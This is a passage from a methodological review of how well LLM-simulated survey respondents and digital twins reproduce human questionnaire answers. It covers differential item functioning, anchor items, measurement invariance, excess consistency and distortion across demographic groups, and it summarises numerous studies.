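log odds of agreeing = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × simulated + b₃ × older + b₄ × simulated × older

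The coefficient b₄ measures group-specific distortion. The next table gives an example for respondents with the same, average score.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Real people who agree | 50% (odds 1) | 60% (odds 1.5) |
| Simulated people who agree | 50% (odds 1) | 75% (odds 3) |

The simulation is accurate for younger people, so b₂ is 0. In reality, older people agree more often than equally traditional younger people, so b₃ is ln(1.5) = 0.41. The simulation doubles the real odds of agreement among older people, so b₄ is ln(2) = 0.69. If the simulation had ignored age and put agreement at 50% in both groups, b₄ would be −0.41.

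A b₄ of zero means that the simulation multiplies the odds by the same factor in both groups, but the errors in percentage points can still differ. For example, doubling the odds raises agreement from 50% to 67% in one group but only from 90% to 95% in another, so researchers should also calculate the predicted percentages. For rating scales, an ordinary linear regression gives b₄ in steps of the answer scale, which matches the definition of distortion in the previous section. To test whether the simulation exaggerates an item's link with the trait more in one group, the researcher adds the score's interactions with source and with group, and the three-way interaction.

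The same approach extends to combinations of characteristics. Wallin and Huang give the example of an item that works normally for girls and for multilingual students in general, but differently for multilingual girls. Combining characteristics quickly produces very small groups, so they describe a multilevel model that pulls each small group's estimate towards what its characteristics would predict separately. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can hide a distortion that affects only one small group.

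### When every item shifts

Like invariance tests, DIF tests miss errors that affect every item equally. If simulated people answer every tradition item 0.4 steps too high, their rest scores rise too. The researcher therefore matches them with more traditional real people, who also answer each item 0.4 steps higher, and the test shows no DIF.

A better statistical test wouldn't solve this problem, because the answers fit both explanations equally well. For any number c,

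intercept + loading × (trait + c) = (intercept + loading × c) + loading × trait

Simulated people whose trait is too high by c give the same answers as simulated people who have the correct trait but an error in each item equal to its loading times c. Without further assumptions, the answers therefore show only how the items differ from each other.

Researchers usually add the missing assumption by choosing anchor items, which they take to work the same way in both groups. The choice can change every result. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items, two of which have DIF. Applied to a simulation, their numbers are errors in the log odds of agreeing:

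| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Simulated people's average trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Errors with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows describe the same answers, but choosing item 5 as the anchor makes three sound items look faulty and the simulated people look too traditional. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) shows the same problem in a real exam with 13 questions. With the first question as the anchor, nearly all the others appeared to differ in difficulty between two groups of students. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that faulty anchors cause more false alarms and make real DIF harder to detect.

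One common remedy is purification, in which the researcher first uses all the items for matching, then removes the flagged ones from the matching score and tests every item again, repeating this until the list of flagged items stops changing. Zwick found that purification helps when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can make DIF harder to detect when errors in opposite directions balance out. She recommends it when nothing is known about the likely pattern of DIF. But Wallin and Huang point out that a stable list doesn't prove the remaining items are sound.

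Other methods choose the explanation with the smallest total error across items. When all loadings are equal, this means treating the median error as zero. In the five-item example, the median is 0, so these methods find the two faulty items. Like alignment, they fail when a simulation distorts most items in the same direction, as it might if a model's stereotype of religious people affected its answers to most items on a tradition scale.

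### Matching on the real person's score

With digital twins, the researcher can avoid the blind spot by matching each twin on the real person's rest score instead of the twin's own. The table shows how this changes the results for a scale of four items with equal loadings, assuming the scores contain no random error.

| Error in the simulation | Results when matching on the twin's own rest score | Results when matching on the real person's rest score |
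|---|---|---|
| All four items 0.4 too high | No DIF | All four items 0.4 too high |
| One item 0.4 too high | That item 0.4 too high, the other three 0.13 too low | That item 0.4 too high |

In the second row, matching on the twin's own score makes the three sound items look faulty. The rest score used to test each of them is the average of the other three answers, which is 0.13 too high (0.4 ÷ 3) because it includes the faulty item. As a result, the researcher compares each twin with people who are slightly too traditional.

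When a twin is matched on the real person's score, uniform DIF on a rating item is the average difference between the twin's and the person's answers. This difference includes errors in the trait as well as errors in the item. Repeating the comparison with the twin matched on its own score helps separate them. If the twins' answers are too high on every item in the first comparison but show no DIF in the second, the problem affects the whole scale. This method doesn't work for invented personas, which have no real person's score to match.

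Real scores also contain random error, and this affects the two kinds of matching differently. Someone with a very high tradition score probably owes part of it to chance. The best estimate of a person's trait therefore lies between the score and the group's average:

expected trait = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

Suppose the matching score has a reliability of 0.63, and the simulated people are half a standard deviation too traditional. They will then be 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.19 standard deviations more traditional than real people with the same score. If every item has a loading of 0.8, each will look about 0.15 steps too high. These small errors are part of the equal shift, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that each item has its own problem.

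Differences in reliability cause another false result. For example, real and simulated people might have the same distribution of traditionalism, but the score might have a reliability of 0.63 for real people and 0.94 for simulated ones, whose answers are too consistent. Among people who score one standard deviation of the trait above average, the expected trait would then be 0.63 standard deviations above average for real people and 0.94 for simulated ones. On an item with a loading of 0.8, the simulated people would answer about 0.25 steps higher than real people with the same score, and at low scores they would answer lower. This looks like non-uniform DIF even if the loadings are equal. Item response models reduce both problems because they account for random error in the score.

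Matching on the real person's score avoids these two errors, since the twin and the person then have the same score and should have the same trait level. It also protects the test for group-specific distortion from unreliability in the score. Controlling for an unreliable score leaves some of the difference in traditionalism between older and younger people, but this remainder affects real people and their twins equally, so it cancels out of b₄ in a linear regression.

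A smaller error remains. If a person was in an unusually conventional mood on the day they answered, the mood raised both their rest score and their answer to the tested item, but didn't affect their twin. This makes the twin's answers seem to depend too weakly on the trait. Matching on a rest score from another day solves this.

The matching score should also never include the answer that the researcher is trying to predict. Zhang and Ma found that, across tasks, twins tended to answer too low when people answered high and too high when people answered low. Some of this would happen even with perfect twins, because people's answers are partly chance. If a measure has a reliability of 0.63 and the twin gets the person's trait exactly right, the twin's error still changes by −0.37 on average for each extra point in the person's score. Single answers are usually less reliable than scale scores,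 so the effect on them is stronger. In Zhang and Ma's personality study, the slopes relating the twins' errors to people's answers came closer to zero when the prompts contained more relevant information about the person. Chance in the people's answers can't explain this difference, because the answers were the same in each case, so part of the pattern was a real weakness of the twins.

### Correcting for many tests

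If a simulation distorts none of 20 items, testing each at the 5% level still produces one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each item needs a p-value below 0.0025. If the researcher also tests each item for distortion in three social groups, those tests count toward the total.

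This correction can be too strict when the tests are related, as they are for items on the same scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which looks for DIF in a safety test for language models, describes a more precise method. The method generates 5,000 datasets from a statistical model without DIF, records the largest test statistic in each, and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. If no item has DIF, the chance of any false alarm across the whole questionnaire is then about 5%.

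Neither correction fixes p-values that are wrong because the test treats outputs from one model as independent people. The bootstrap over people and prompt wordings also works here, provided the researcher repeats the whole DIF analysis, including any purification, in each round.

### Comparing chatbots with students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tried these methods on a chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice questions and 931 high school students, and on the quantitative section of a university entrance exam with 40 questions and more than 4,800 test takers. They gave both exams to six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and ran each chatbot 20 times. They pooled the 120 runs into one focal group and selected respondents to get ten humans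 for every chatbot run.

They matched chatbots and humans on the rest score and dropped humans whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. For the Mantel-Haenszel test, they formed up to four strata and flagged an item if the result was significant and the odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction. For logistic regression, they flagged an item if the result was significant and R² improved by at least 0.035.

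| | Chemistry test | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | 17 of 22 | 29 of 40 |
| Items flagged by logistic regression | 10 of 22 | 10 of 40 |

Both methods flagged the same 20 items among these, but for every item, one method showed a chatbot advantage and the other a disadvantage. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between the methods, but the Mantel-Haenszel results more likely have a reversed sign. The raw results agree with the regression on all ten chemistry items. For example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs answered question 6 correctly, although the two groups had similar overall scores. The regression shows a chatbot disadvantage on this question, while the Mantel-Haenszel results show an advantage.

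To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues created 50 placebo datasets for each exam by replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen humans, then repeated both analyses. Any flagged question was a false alarm, since both groups were human. On the entrance exam, logistic regression flagged nothing in any of the 50 datasets. On the chemistry test, it flagged each of three questions in 8 to 11 datasets, a false-positive rate of 16 to 22%. These questions barely correlated with the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). The Mantel-Haenszel test produced scattered false alarms on both exams, at rates of up to 10% for individual questions.

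Zeinfeld and colleagues concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was too noisy to use alone. They recommend logistic regression, restricted to items whose correlation with the rest score is at least 0.20 among humans. The placebo results suggest that the Mantel-Haenszel test is less noisy than they concluded. On the entrance exam, it raised 67 false alarms in 2,000 tests (40 items in 50 datasets), or 3.4%, below the 5% that its significance level allows. The regression may raise fewer false alarms largely because its size requirement is stricter. The worked item with a common odds ratio of 2.43 would also fail that requirement, so a researcher who adopts it will raise fewer false alarms but may miss large errors.

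The placebo test also leaves out a source of false alarms. The 60 humans in each placebo group answered independently, but the 120 chatbot runs came from only six models. To imitate the chatbot group more closely, a placebo group could take six humans and copy each one's answers 20 times, with a little random variation. The placebo groups would then contain as little independent information as the chatbot group, and would probably trigger many more false alarms.

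The exams had correct answers, and the chatbots took them without personas. Two chemistry experts who reviewed the flagged questions found that the chatbots applied formal rules well but interpreted diagrams and subtle wording badly. These findings concern ability, so they don't show whether a simulation preserves values. Researchers can still use the procedure to study values by recording agreement instead of correct answers. They can match real and simulated people on a values scale, test every item with both methods, and run the same analysis on groups of real people to see how many false alarms to expect.

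## What structural tests of simulated questionnaires have found

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run an invariance or DIF test comparing real and simulated people on Schwartz's values questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or items from the World Values Survey. Researchers have mostly run structural tests on questionnaires about work, personality and health, and more recently about political attitudes. In these tests, simulations usually get the direction of a relationship right, but their answers tend to vary too little and agree too closely with each other. How well they reproduce a questionnaire's factor structure depends on the questionnaire and the model.

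### Invariance between people and simulations

Cipriani and colleagues ran the full sequence of invariance tests on four questionnaires, comparing real Britons with Britons simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Two already existed, and the team developed the other two from factor analyses of simulated answers and then gave them to people.

| Questionnaire | CFI at the configural step | Fall in CFI with equal loadings | Fall with equal intercepts | Fall with equal error variances |
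|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change (existing) | .894 | .041 | .091 | .762 |
| Confidence with information technology (existing) | .953 | .016 | .031 | .087 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (new) | .980 | .008 | .011 | .961 |
| Anxiety about AI (new) | .962 | .006 | .007 | .559 |

Only the questionnaire on anxiety about AI clearly passed the test of equal intercepts, by the usual limit of a .010 fall in CFI. Cipriani and colleagues also count the fall of .011 as a pass, and their abstract reports "consistent configural and metric invariance". But the climate questionnaire failed the first step, which tests configural invariance, and the technology questionnaire failed the CFI criterion for equal loadings, which is part of the test of metric invariance. All four questionnaires failed the last step, perhaps partly because the team averaged three answers for each simulated person.

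The new questionnaires may have done better because the team chose their items using the same simulated answers it used to test invariance, so the simulated group was likely to fit well. Still, the factor structures also fitted the new human samples reasonably well (CFI of .963 and .943), which is useful to researchers who want a cheap pilot of a questionnaire. The results for the existing questionnaires are a better guide to how well a simulation reproduces an established scale.

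The averages were a poor guide to the structure. On the climate questionnaire, none of the four subscale averages differed significantly between real and simulated people, yet it was the only questionnaire to fail at the first step. The AI anxiety questionnaire passed that step, although four of its five averages differed. The variances differed significantly on all 18 subscales across the four studies.

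Simulated men and women passed every step on the two new questionnaires but failed at the intercepts on the two existing ones. The team did not report the same test for real men and women. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, compares simulated and real men and women on a depression questionnaire. Personas from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude showed differential item functioning (DIF) between men and women, but in a different pattern from the human data. Further analyses suggested that chance variation between samples explained the simulated DIF better than the items' wording did.

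### Factor structure compared with chance

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė tested far more models, 37 in all, on one set of human data. The data were 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 items on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to organisational change and engagement with change. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees and, for each profile, answered all 68 items in one prompt. A profile gave 11 facts, such as the employee's age, their position and how much their employer had recently changed.

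They also tried a formal invariance check but left it out of their scores because the factor models often failed to converge. Instead, they compared loadings using Tucker's congruence. Because they first paired the factors that matched best, some similarity would arise by chance. To measure how much, they shuffled the item labels on the simulated loadings 500 times and recalculated the congruence each time.

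| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 (the other 7 had no valid solution) |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |

Congruence is high whenever the loadings are mostly positive and similar in size, regardless of which items they belong to. Work engagement has the highest congruence, but the evidence is stronger for work performance, where shuffling removes most of the similarity. The average for work engagement would count as fair similarity under the usual rule of thumb, even though ten of the 37 models did no better than chance on that questionnaire.

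Simulated answers also distinguished related concepts less clearly than people's answers did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the correlations between items from different subscales with those between items from the same subscale. By a common criterion (a ratio above 0.85), 67% of subscale pairs were too similar to distinguish in the simulations, compared with 33% among people. They suggest that a model may read a profile as "hardworking" and then answer every item about work accordingly, but they did not test this.

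Personality studies have found similar problems. *Not Yet* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with 1,559 people on a 60-item questionnaire and 7,204 people on a 100-item one. The models reproduced the broad patterns well but did worse on individual items. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared answers from 111 Italian students with answers from GPT-4-turbo, using two items for each of five personality traits. The model's correlations among traits resembled the human ones only modestly when the prompt specified only an Italian student (r = 0.37), and hardly at all when it described a particular student (r = 0.08). This is weak evidence that personas make the match worse, because five traits give only ten correlations to compare. With so few, an r of 0.37 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to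 0.8.

### Right direction, wrong size

Among the Lithuanian employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged at work, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. The indirect effect of attitudes through engagement was 0.16, meaning that an employee one standard deviation higher on attitudes would be expected to rate their performance 0.16 standard deviations higher because of greater engagement. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 36 of the 37 models reproduced the direction of this effect, but the median model's effect was 0.42.

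Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then checked seven other chains of this kind, none of which had a significant indirect effect among people. When they pooled the models' answers, four of the seven effects were significant. Pooling makes even small effects significant, and some of the human effects may be real but too small to detect with 263 people. The results for single models are more informative, because each had only 100 simulated respondents. The median model still produced two significant effects out of seven, and GPT-5.4-mini produced six.

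To see how the models used a profile, the researchers changed one fact in it and ran the questionnaire again.

| Fact changed | Average shift in simulated answers (human standard deviations) | Average difference between the real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | Not significant on any subscale |

These averages look excellent, but the shift for managers ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 across models, so an individual model's shift may be far too small or too large. The human figure for education is also uncertain because only 15 respondents stopped at secondary education. The two columns measure slightly different things because real managers also differ from other employees in age, education and experience, while the simulated shift comes from the job alone. A model that matches the real gap may therefore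 exaggerate the effect of the job.

*How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues, 2025) also found that simulation reproduced the direction of a group difference but not its size. GPT-4o impersonated 826 Spanish students and answered a 24-item personality questionnaire in six languages. Women scored higher than men on neuroticism in every language, as they do in a real Spanish sample. In Spanish, the simulated gap was 0.85 points on a scale from 0 to 6, while the real gap was 0.58. Average scores could be much further off, with simulated students averaging 2.21 on extraversion and real students 4.56.

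These errors matter to anyone who uses simulated data to predict real outcomes. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used simulated answers to fit regressions that predict performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested them on real employees. A regression fitted to other real employees had an R² of 0.28. The 37 regressions fitted to simulated answers had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average performance for every employee, although four of them did at least as well as the regression fitted to real employees. R² also falls when predictions are too high or too low overall, so some of the others may still have ranked employees usefully.

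### Too little variation

Real Lithuanian employees used more of the answer scale than simulated ones. The standard deviation of one person's answers across items averaged 1.19 steps among people and 0.79 in the simulations. People also differed more from each other. In the median model, the spread of answers was 55% of the human spread for a work performance item and 47% for work engagement items. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did, and the middle more often.

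*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, a Korean study by Eunjeong Song and Sehee Hong, found that simulated respondents almost never chose answers at the bottom of the scale. The study compared 6,245 adults with 1,300 personas matched on age, education, region and sex, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Its 14 items asked whether people could do things like send a file or scan for malware without help.

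| Seven items on computers | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of "not at all" | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| People who answered "not at all" to every item | 14.2% | 0% |
| Cronbach's alpha | .965 | .944 |

Among real people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86% answered "not at all" to all seven items, but no persona in that group did. Song and Hong registered three possible remedies before generating more answers. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes and reversing the order of the options barely helped. Adding details about each persona's devices and internet use raised the share of "not at all" answers only to about 1.3%.

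Missing information explains only part of the problem. When the prompt stated that a person had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer items and the next answer up for 75%. Real people who reported this chose "not at all" for 78%. A questionnaire designer relying on the simulated data would probably have merged the two lowest answers. Merging them in the human data would have given 26% of people the lowest possible score.

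### Too much consistency

Reliability was high despite all this, so Song and Hong judged the simulated answers on a scale calibrated on real people. Their statistic, infit, compares how far answers stray from the statistical model's predictions with how far they would be expected to stray. The expected value is 1, and values below 0.70 mean that the answers are too predictable. In the simulation, 12 of the 14 items had values between 0.45 and 0.68, while the human values ranged from 0.80 to 1.27.

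The exceptions were the two items on scanning for malware, a single task that appears in both halves of the questionnaire. The simulated people found these items far too hard relative to the others. The error was 1.8 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring steps were about a sixth of what they should have been (e^1.8 ≈ 6). This is in effect differential item functioning (DIF).

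Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found excessive consistency. Alpha was higher than the human value in 79% of model and subscale combinations, though usually by only about .05. Zhang and Ma's digital twins fit this pattern too, since their loadings on a personality test were often too high.

But earlier simulations could be far too inconsistent. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, Petrov and colleagues built 1,000 personas from the demographics of real Britons. With these personas, GPT-3.5 reached an alpha of .70 on only three of 13 subscales, and GPT-4 on only four. GPT-4 reached .70 on all 13 when the personas were short descriptions of invented people.

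The likely reason is that a persona implies more about some traits than others. Both Petrov et al. and Song and Hong asked each item in a separate call, so only the persona could link the answers. Age and education are strong clues to whether someone can install a printer, but weak clues to whether they are hostile or creative.

Consistency can even vary within one questionnaire. In the Spanish version used by Ferreira and colleagues, alpha was .97 for extraversion but .13 for a scale measuring how favourably people present themselves. Extraversion scores also varied more among simulated students than among real ones (standard deviations of 2.67 and 1.83), which seems to contradict the general lack of variation. Excessive consistency can explain it. The variance of a total score is

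variance of total = k × item variance × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. For six yes/no items with evenly split answers, the item variance is 0.25. If r is 0.3, the total has a standard deviation of 1.94. If r is 0.9, it has one of 2.87, because most people then answer all six items the same way. If each item also had only two-thirds of its proper standard deviation, the two errors would almost exactly cancel, and the spread of the total would look right. Researchers should therefore check the spread of the items as well as that of the scale.

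### Overall similarity scores

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the distribution of answers, the correlations among items, reliability, the indirect effect and group differences, then combined the five comparisons into one score from 0 to 1. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees whose profiles the models received scored 0.89.

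The last figure overstates the gap between the models and people. The researchers scored the 100 employees against all 263, so the employees were partly compared with themselves. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, they scored every source against the 100 employees alone and added a second sample of 100 real people, which scored below the best models. With samples this small, the score therefore can't show that the best models are worse than real respondents.

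The score also misses obvious differences. For all 37 models, a simple classifier given one real and one simulated respondent could tell which was which at least 97% of the time, but it did no better than guessing on data from the copula. One reason the score misses these differences is that it checks only the pattern of correlations, not their size, so a simulation that doubled all of them would lose nothing on that component. However, a classifier can also pick up differences that wouldn't affect a study's conclusions, so its success does not prove that a simulation is useless.

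Newer models have not closed the gap on this score. The follow-up covered 47 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with little or no reasoning. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no latest release scored higher by that much. The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer instead of text. When the researchers turned each set of probabilities into a single answer, 33 of the 47 ordinary models reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any decision model. One would expect this if a decision model answers each item separately.

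### Political attitudes and values

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) provides the structural evidence closest to values. It simulated respondents to three American surveys on issues such as climate policy, abortion and public spending, using personas that listed age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. Simulated members of the same party were also too alike, with party explaining 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in opinions as it does among real people.

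GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest errors on all of these measures, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. It answered all the items in one call, while the smaller models' answers came from separate probabilities for each item, a method that tends to weaken correlations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same excessive influence of demographics in four models and two subject areas, one of them cross-cultural values. More capable models did no better in that study either.

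Making the answers more random lowers the correlations but also makes personas less consistent over time. Bang and colleagues found that one model's personas then repeated their own answers only 33 to 59% as reliably as real people did ten days later. They instead gave each persona stable traits, including a level of political interest, randomly drawn priorities among six of Schwartz's values, and some departures from the party line. They also adjusted the answers to match human results within each party. On the main survey, these personas were nearly as consistent over time as people and had a correlation error of 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two human samples. Ordinary personas adjusted to be equally consistent had errors of 2.24 to 2.54. Because the values are random, the method can improve a simulated population but not the match with a particular person.

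*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares the correlations among groups' average answers on the World Values Survey. Simulated data can pass this test even if the answers to each question are shuffled among the respondents in a group, because shuffling leaves the group's averages unchanged. Bang and colleagues describe the result as a failure for both persona prompts and fine-tuning.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares simulated and real country averages on 42 items from the European Social Survey. The model reversed the order of countries on 11 items. Ten of these were among the 13 items on which a higher number means less of what the question asks about. The direction of the scale explained 66% of the differences in accuracy between items. DIF tests on values should check for this problem, because a researcher who saw only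 the reversed results might conclude that the model misjudges a value when it is mishandling the answer scale.

Research on models' own answers gives another reason to check for this. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires, in which response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variance in models' answers and 9 to 16% of the variance in people's. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* reports that a single dimension explained 47% of the differences among 50 models across 45 questionnaires. That dimension partly reflected how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and how strongly it tends to give socially desirable answers. Neither result shows that personas follow the same patterns, so a test that uses a values questionnaire should include reversed items to check.

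The human data for a direct test already exist. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) uses public data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups who answered a Schwartz questionnaire with three items for each of 19 values. Some questionnaires suit such a test better than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites evidence that the short Schwartz questionnaire has equal loadings across countries. *GYROval* cites an analysis in which Welzel's index of emancipative values, built from World Values Survey items, mostly failed tests of this property.

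*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes public data on the moral judgments of 1,282 Norwegians. Their scores for care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and their scores for loyalty, authority and purity correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between these two sets of scores were only 0.08 to 0.37. If simulated Norwegians were as overly consistent as the simulated American voters, their correlations between the two sets would be higher than this.

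## Which groups simulated survey answers distort

Opinion polls usually break results down by party, race, age and education, and simulated samples have done badly on these breakdowns. In the Pew Research Center's September 2026 test of digital twins, Smith and colleagues reported large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The test's chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (2026) also reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

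A simulation can misrepresent a group by getting its average answer wrong, overstating or understating its differences from other groups, making its members' answers too similar, or wrongly predicting the answers of people who belong to two groups.

Most studies of these errors compare answers to single questions, without the invariance or DIF tests described earlier. They therefore can't show whether a simulation makes Republicans, for example, too conservative in general or distorts only their answers to particular questions.

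### Groups with the least accurate answers

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with people's answers to ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Overall, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

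Digital twins show a similar pattern, even though the model is given far more information about each person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared twins and people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins' answers correlated with the people's at only 0.20 on average, and were modestly more accurate than the same model's answers without personal information. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

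People's own inconsistency explains only part of the low correlation. If people's answers correlated at 0.6 with their own answers on another day, a twin that captured everything stable about them would reach a correlation of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6), nearly four times what the twins achieved.

The most detailed figures on political parties come from an unfinished draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*. They simulated respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of over 17,000 Americans, on 30 policy questions about abortion, guns, immigration, health care, trade and the environment. The table shows the median error across the 30 questions, in percentage points, for five of their models.

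| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 11.8 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Every model tested had a larger error for Republicans than for Democrats. None of these models was among the strongest available by December 2026, but Pew's results from September show the same weakness.

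The survey company Verasight found a different order, with the largest errors for Democrats. Morris and colleagues built the strongest polling simulation they could, and its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. Verasight sells human surveys, so it benefits when simulations fail, but Shor and colleagues also found that errors were mostly larger within parties than for the whole public.

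Simulated answers for very small groups need more caution. Verasight's first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), used a survey of 1,500 American adults. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes its results for core demographic groups, where the average error was about 8 points. On disapproval of Donald Trump, the error reached 15 points for Black respondents and was as high as 30 points for one of the smallest groups.

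Some of that 30-point error may be sampling error in the human survey. A group that makes up 1% of 1,500 people has 15 members, so the standard error of a percentage near 50% is about 13 points. Even a perfect simulation would often miss the survey's figure by 13 points or more. Sampling error is a less plausible explanation for the error among Black respondents. If they made up 12% of the sample, there were 180 of them, and the standard error was at most 4 points.

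Researchers noticed early on that models' answers match those of educated people better. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared models' answers to Pew's poll questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. Shor and colleagues write that these models matched older adults, Mormons and widowed people especially badly. They also cite a 2024 study by Qu and Wang, which found that models predicted the opinions of educated, upper-class, liberal white American men most accurately.

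Ratto's results from December 2026 suggest that the advantage for educated and affluent people persists in current models. The evidence about liberals is harder to interpret because Santurkar and colleagues mainly measured which groups a model's own answers resembled, while the newer studies measure how well a model impersonates each group. A model could give liberal answers by default and still portray Republicans as more conservative than they are.

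### Gaps between groups

Gemini 3 Flash's errors for Democrats and Republicans were three and five times its error for the whole public, respectively. This suggests that the two groups' errors largely cancel out when combined, as they would if simulated Democrats supported a policy too often and simulated Republicans too rarely.

Shor and colleagues also used the answers to all 30 questions to place real and simulated respondents on a single political scale. In 26 of 27 models, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones. The distance between them was 3.62 times the real distance for the median cloud-based model and 2.2 times for the median small model, one that can run on an ordinary graphics card.

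The smaller models may have done better by accident. Llama 3.1 8B exaggerated the distance between the parties by 59% and matched 68% of individual answers, while Claude 3 Haiku exaggerated it by 256% and matched 72%. A model that makes many random mistakes will give some Democrats typically Republican answers and vice versa, which brings the simulated parties closer together. A realistic gap between groups is therefore weak evidence of an accurate simulation if the model also predicts individuals poorly.

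This analysis comes closer to measuring a latent trait than comparing single answers does. But Shor and colleagues fitted one statistical model to both samples, which assumes equal loadings, meaning that answers to each question are as strongly related to the trait in one sample as in the other. Simulated people who only follow the party line too consistently would therefore also appear to hold more extreme positions.

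Some simulations shrink the gaps between groups instead of exaggerating them. Morris and colleagues found that theirs pulled each group's answers towards an even split, which makes groups on opposite sides of an issue look more alike. Ratto found that models did both, depending on the topic. On some questions, the models removed real differences in people's access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

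In Ratto's results, using the survey's average for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. This can happen when a simulation exaggerates the difference between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group support a policy, using the average of 50% for both is off by 5 points for each. A simulation that puts support at 70% and 30% has the right average and correctly identifies the more supportive group, but it is off by 15 points for each.

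More generally, suppose a simulation gets the overall average right and multiplies every group's distance from it by k:

simulation's error for a group = |k − 1| × the group's real distance from the average

The error from using the average is the group's real distance from it. The simulation therefore does worse than the average if it more than doubles the real differences (k above 2) or reverses them (k below 0). If it only shrinks the differences (k between 0 and 1), it still does better than the average.

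However, the comparison favours the survey average, because that average comes from real answers to the question. A researcher who uses a simulation instead of a survey doesn't have it. The simulation may also lose because it gets the overall level of opinion wrong, even if it describes the differences between groups well. To find out which is the case, researchers can split each group's error into two parts:

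error for a group = error in the overall average + error in the group's distance from the average

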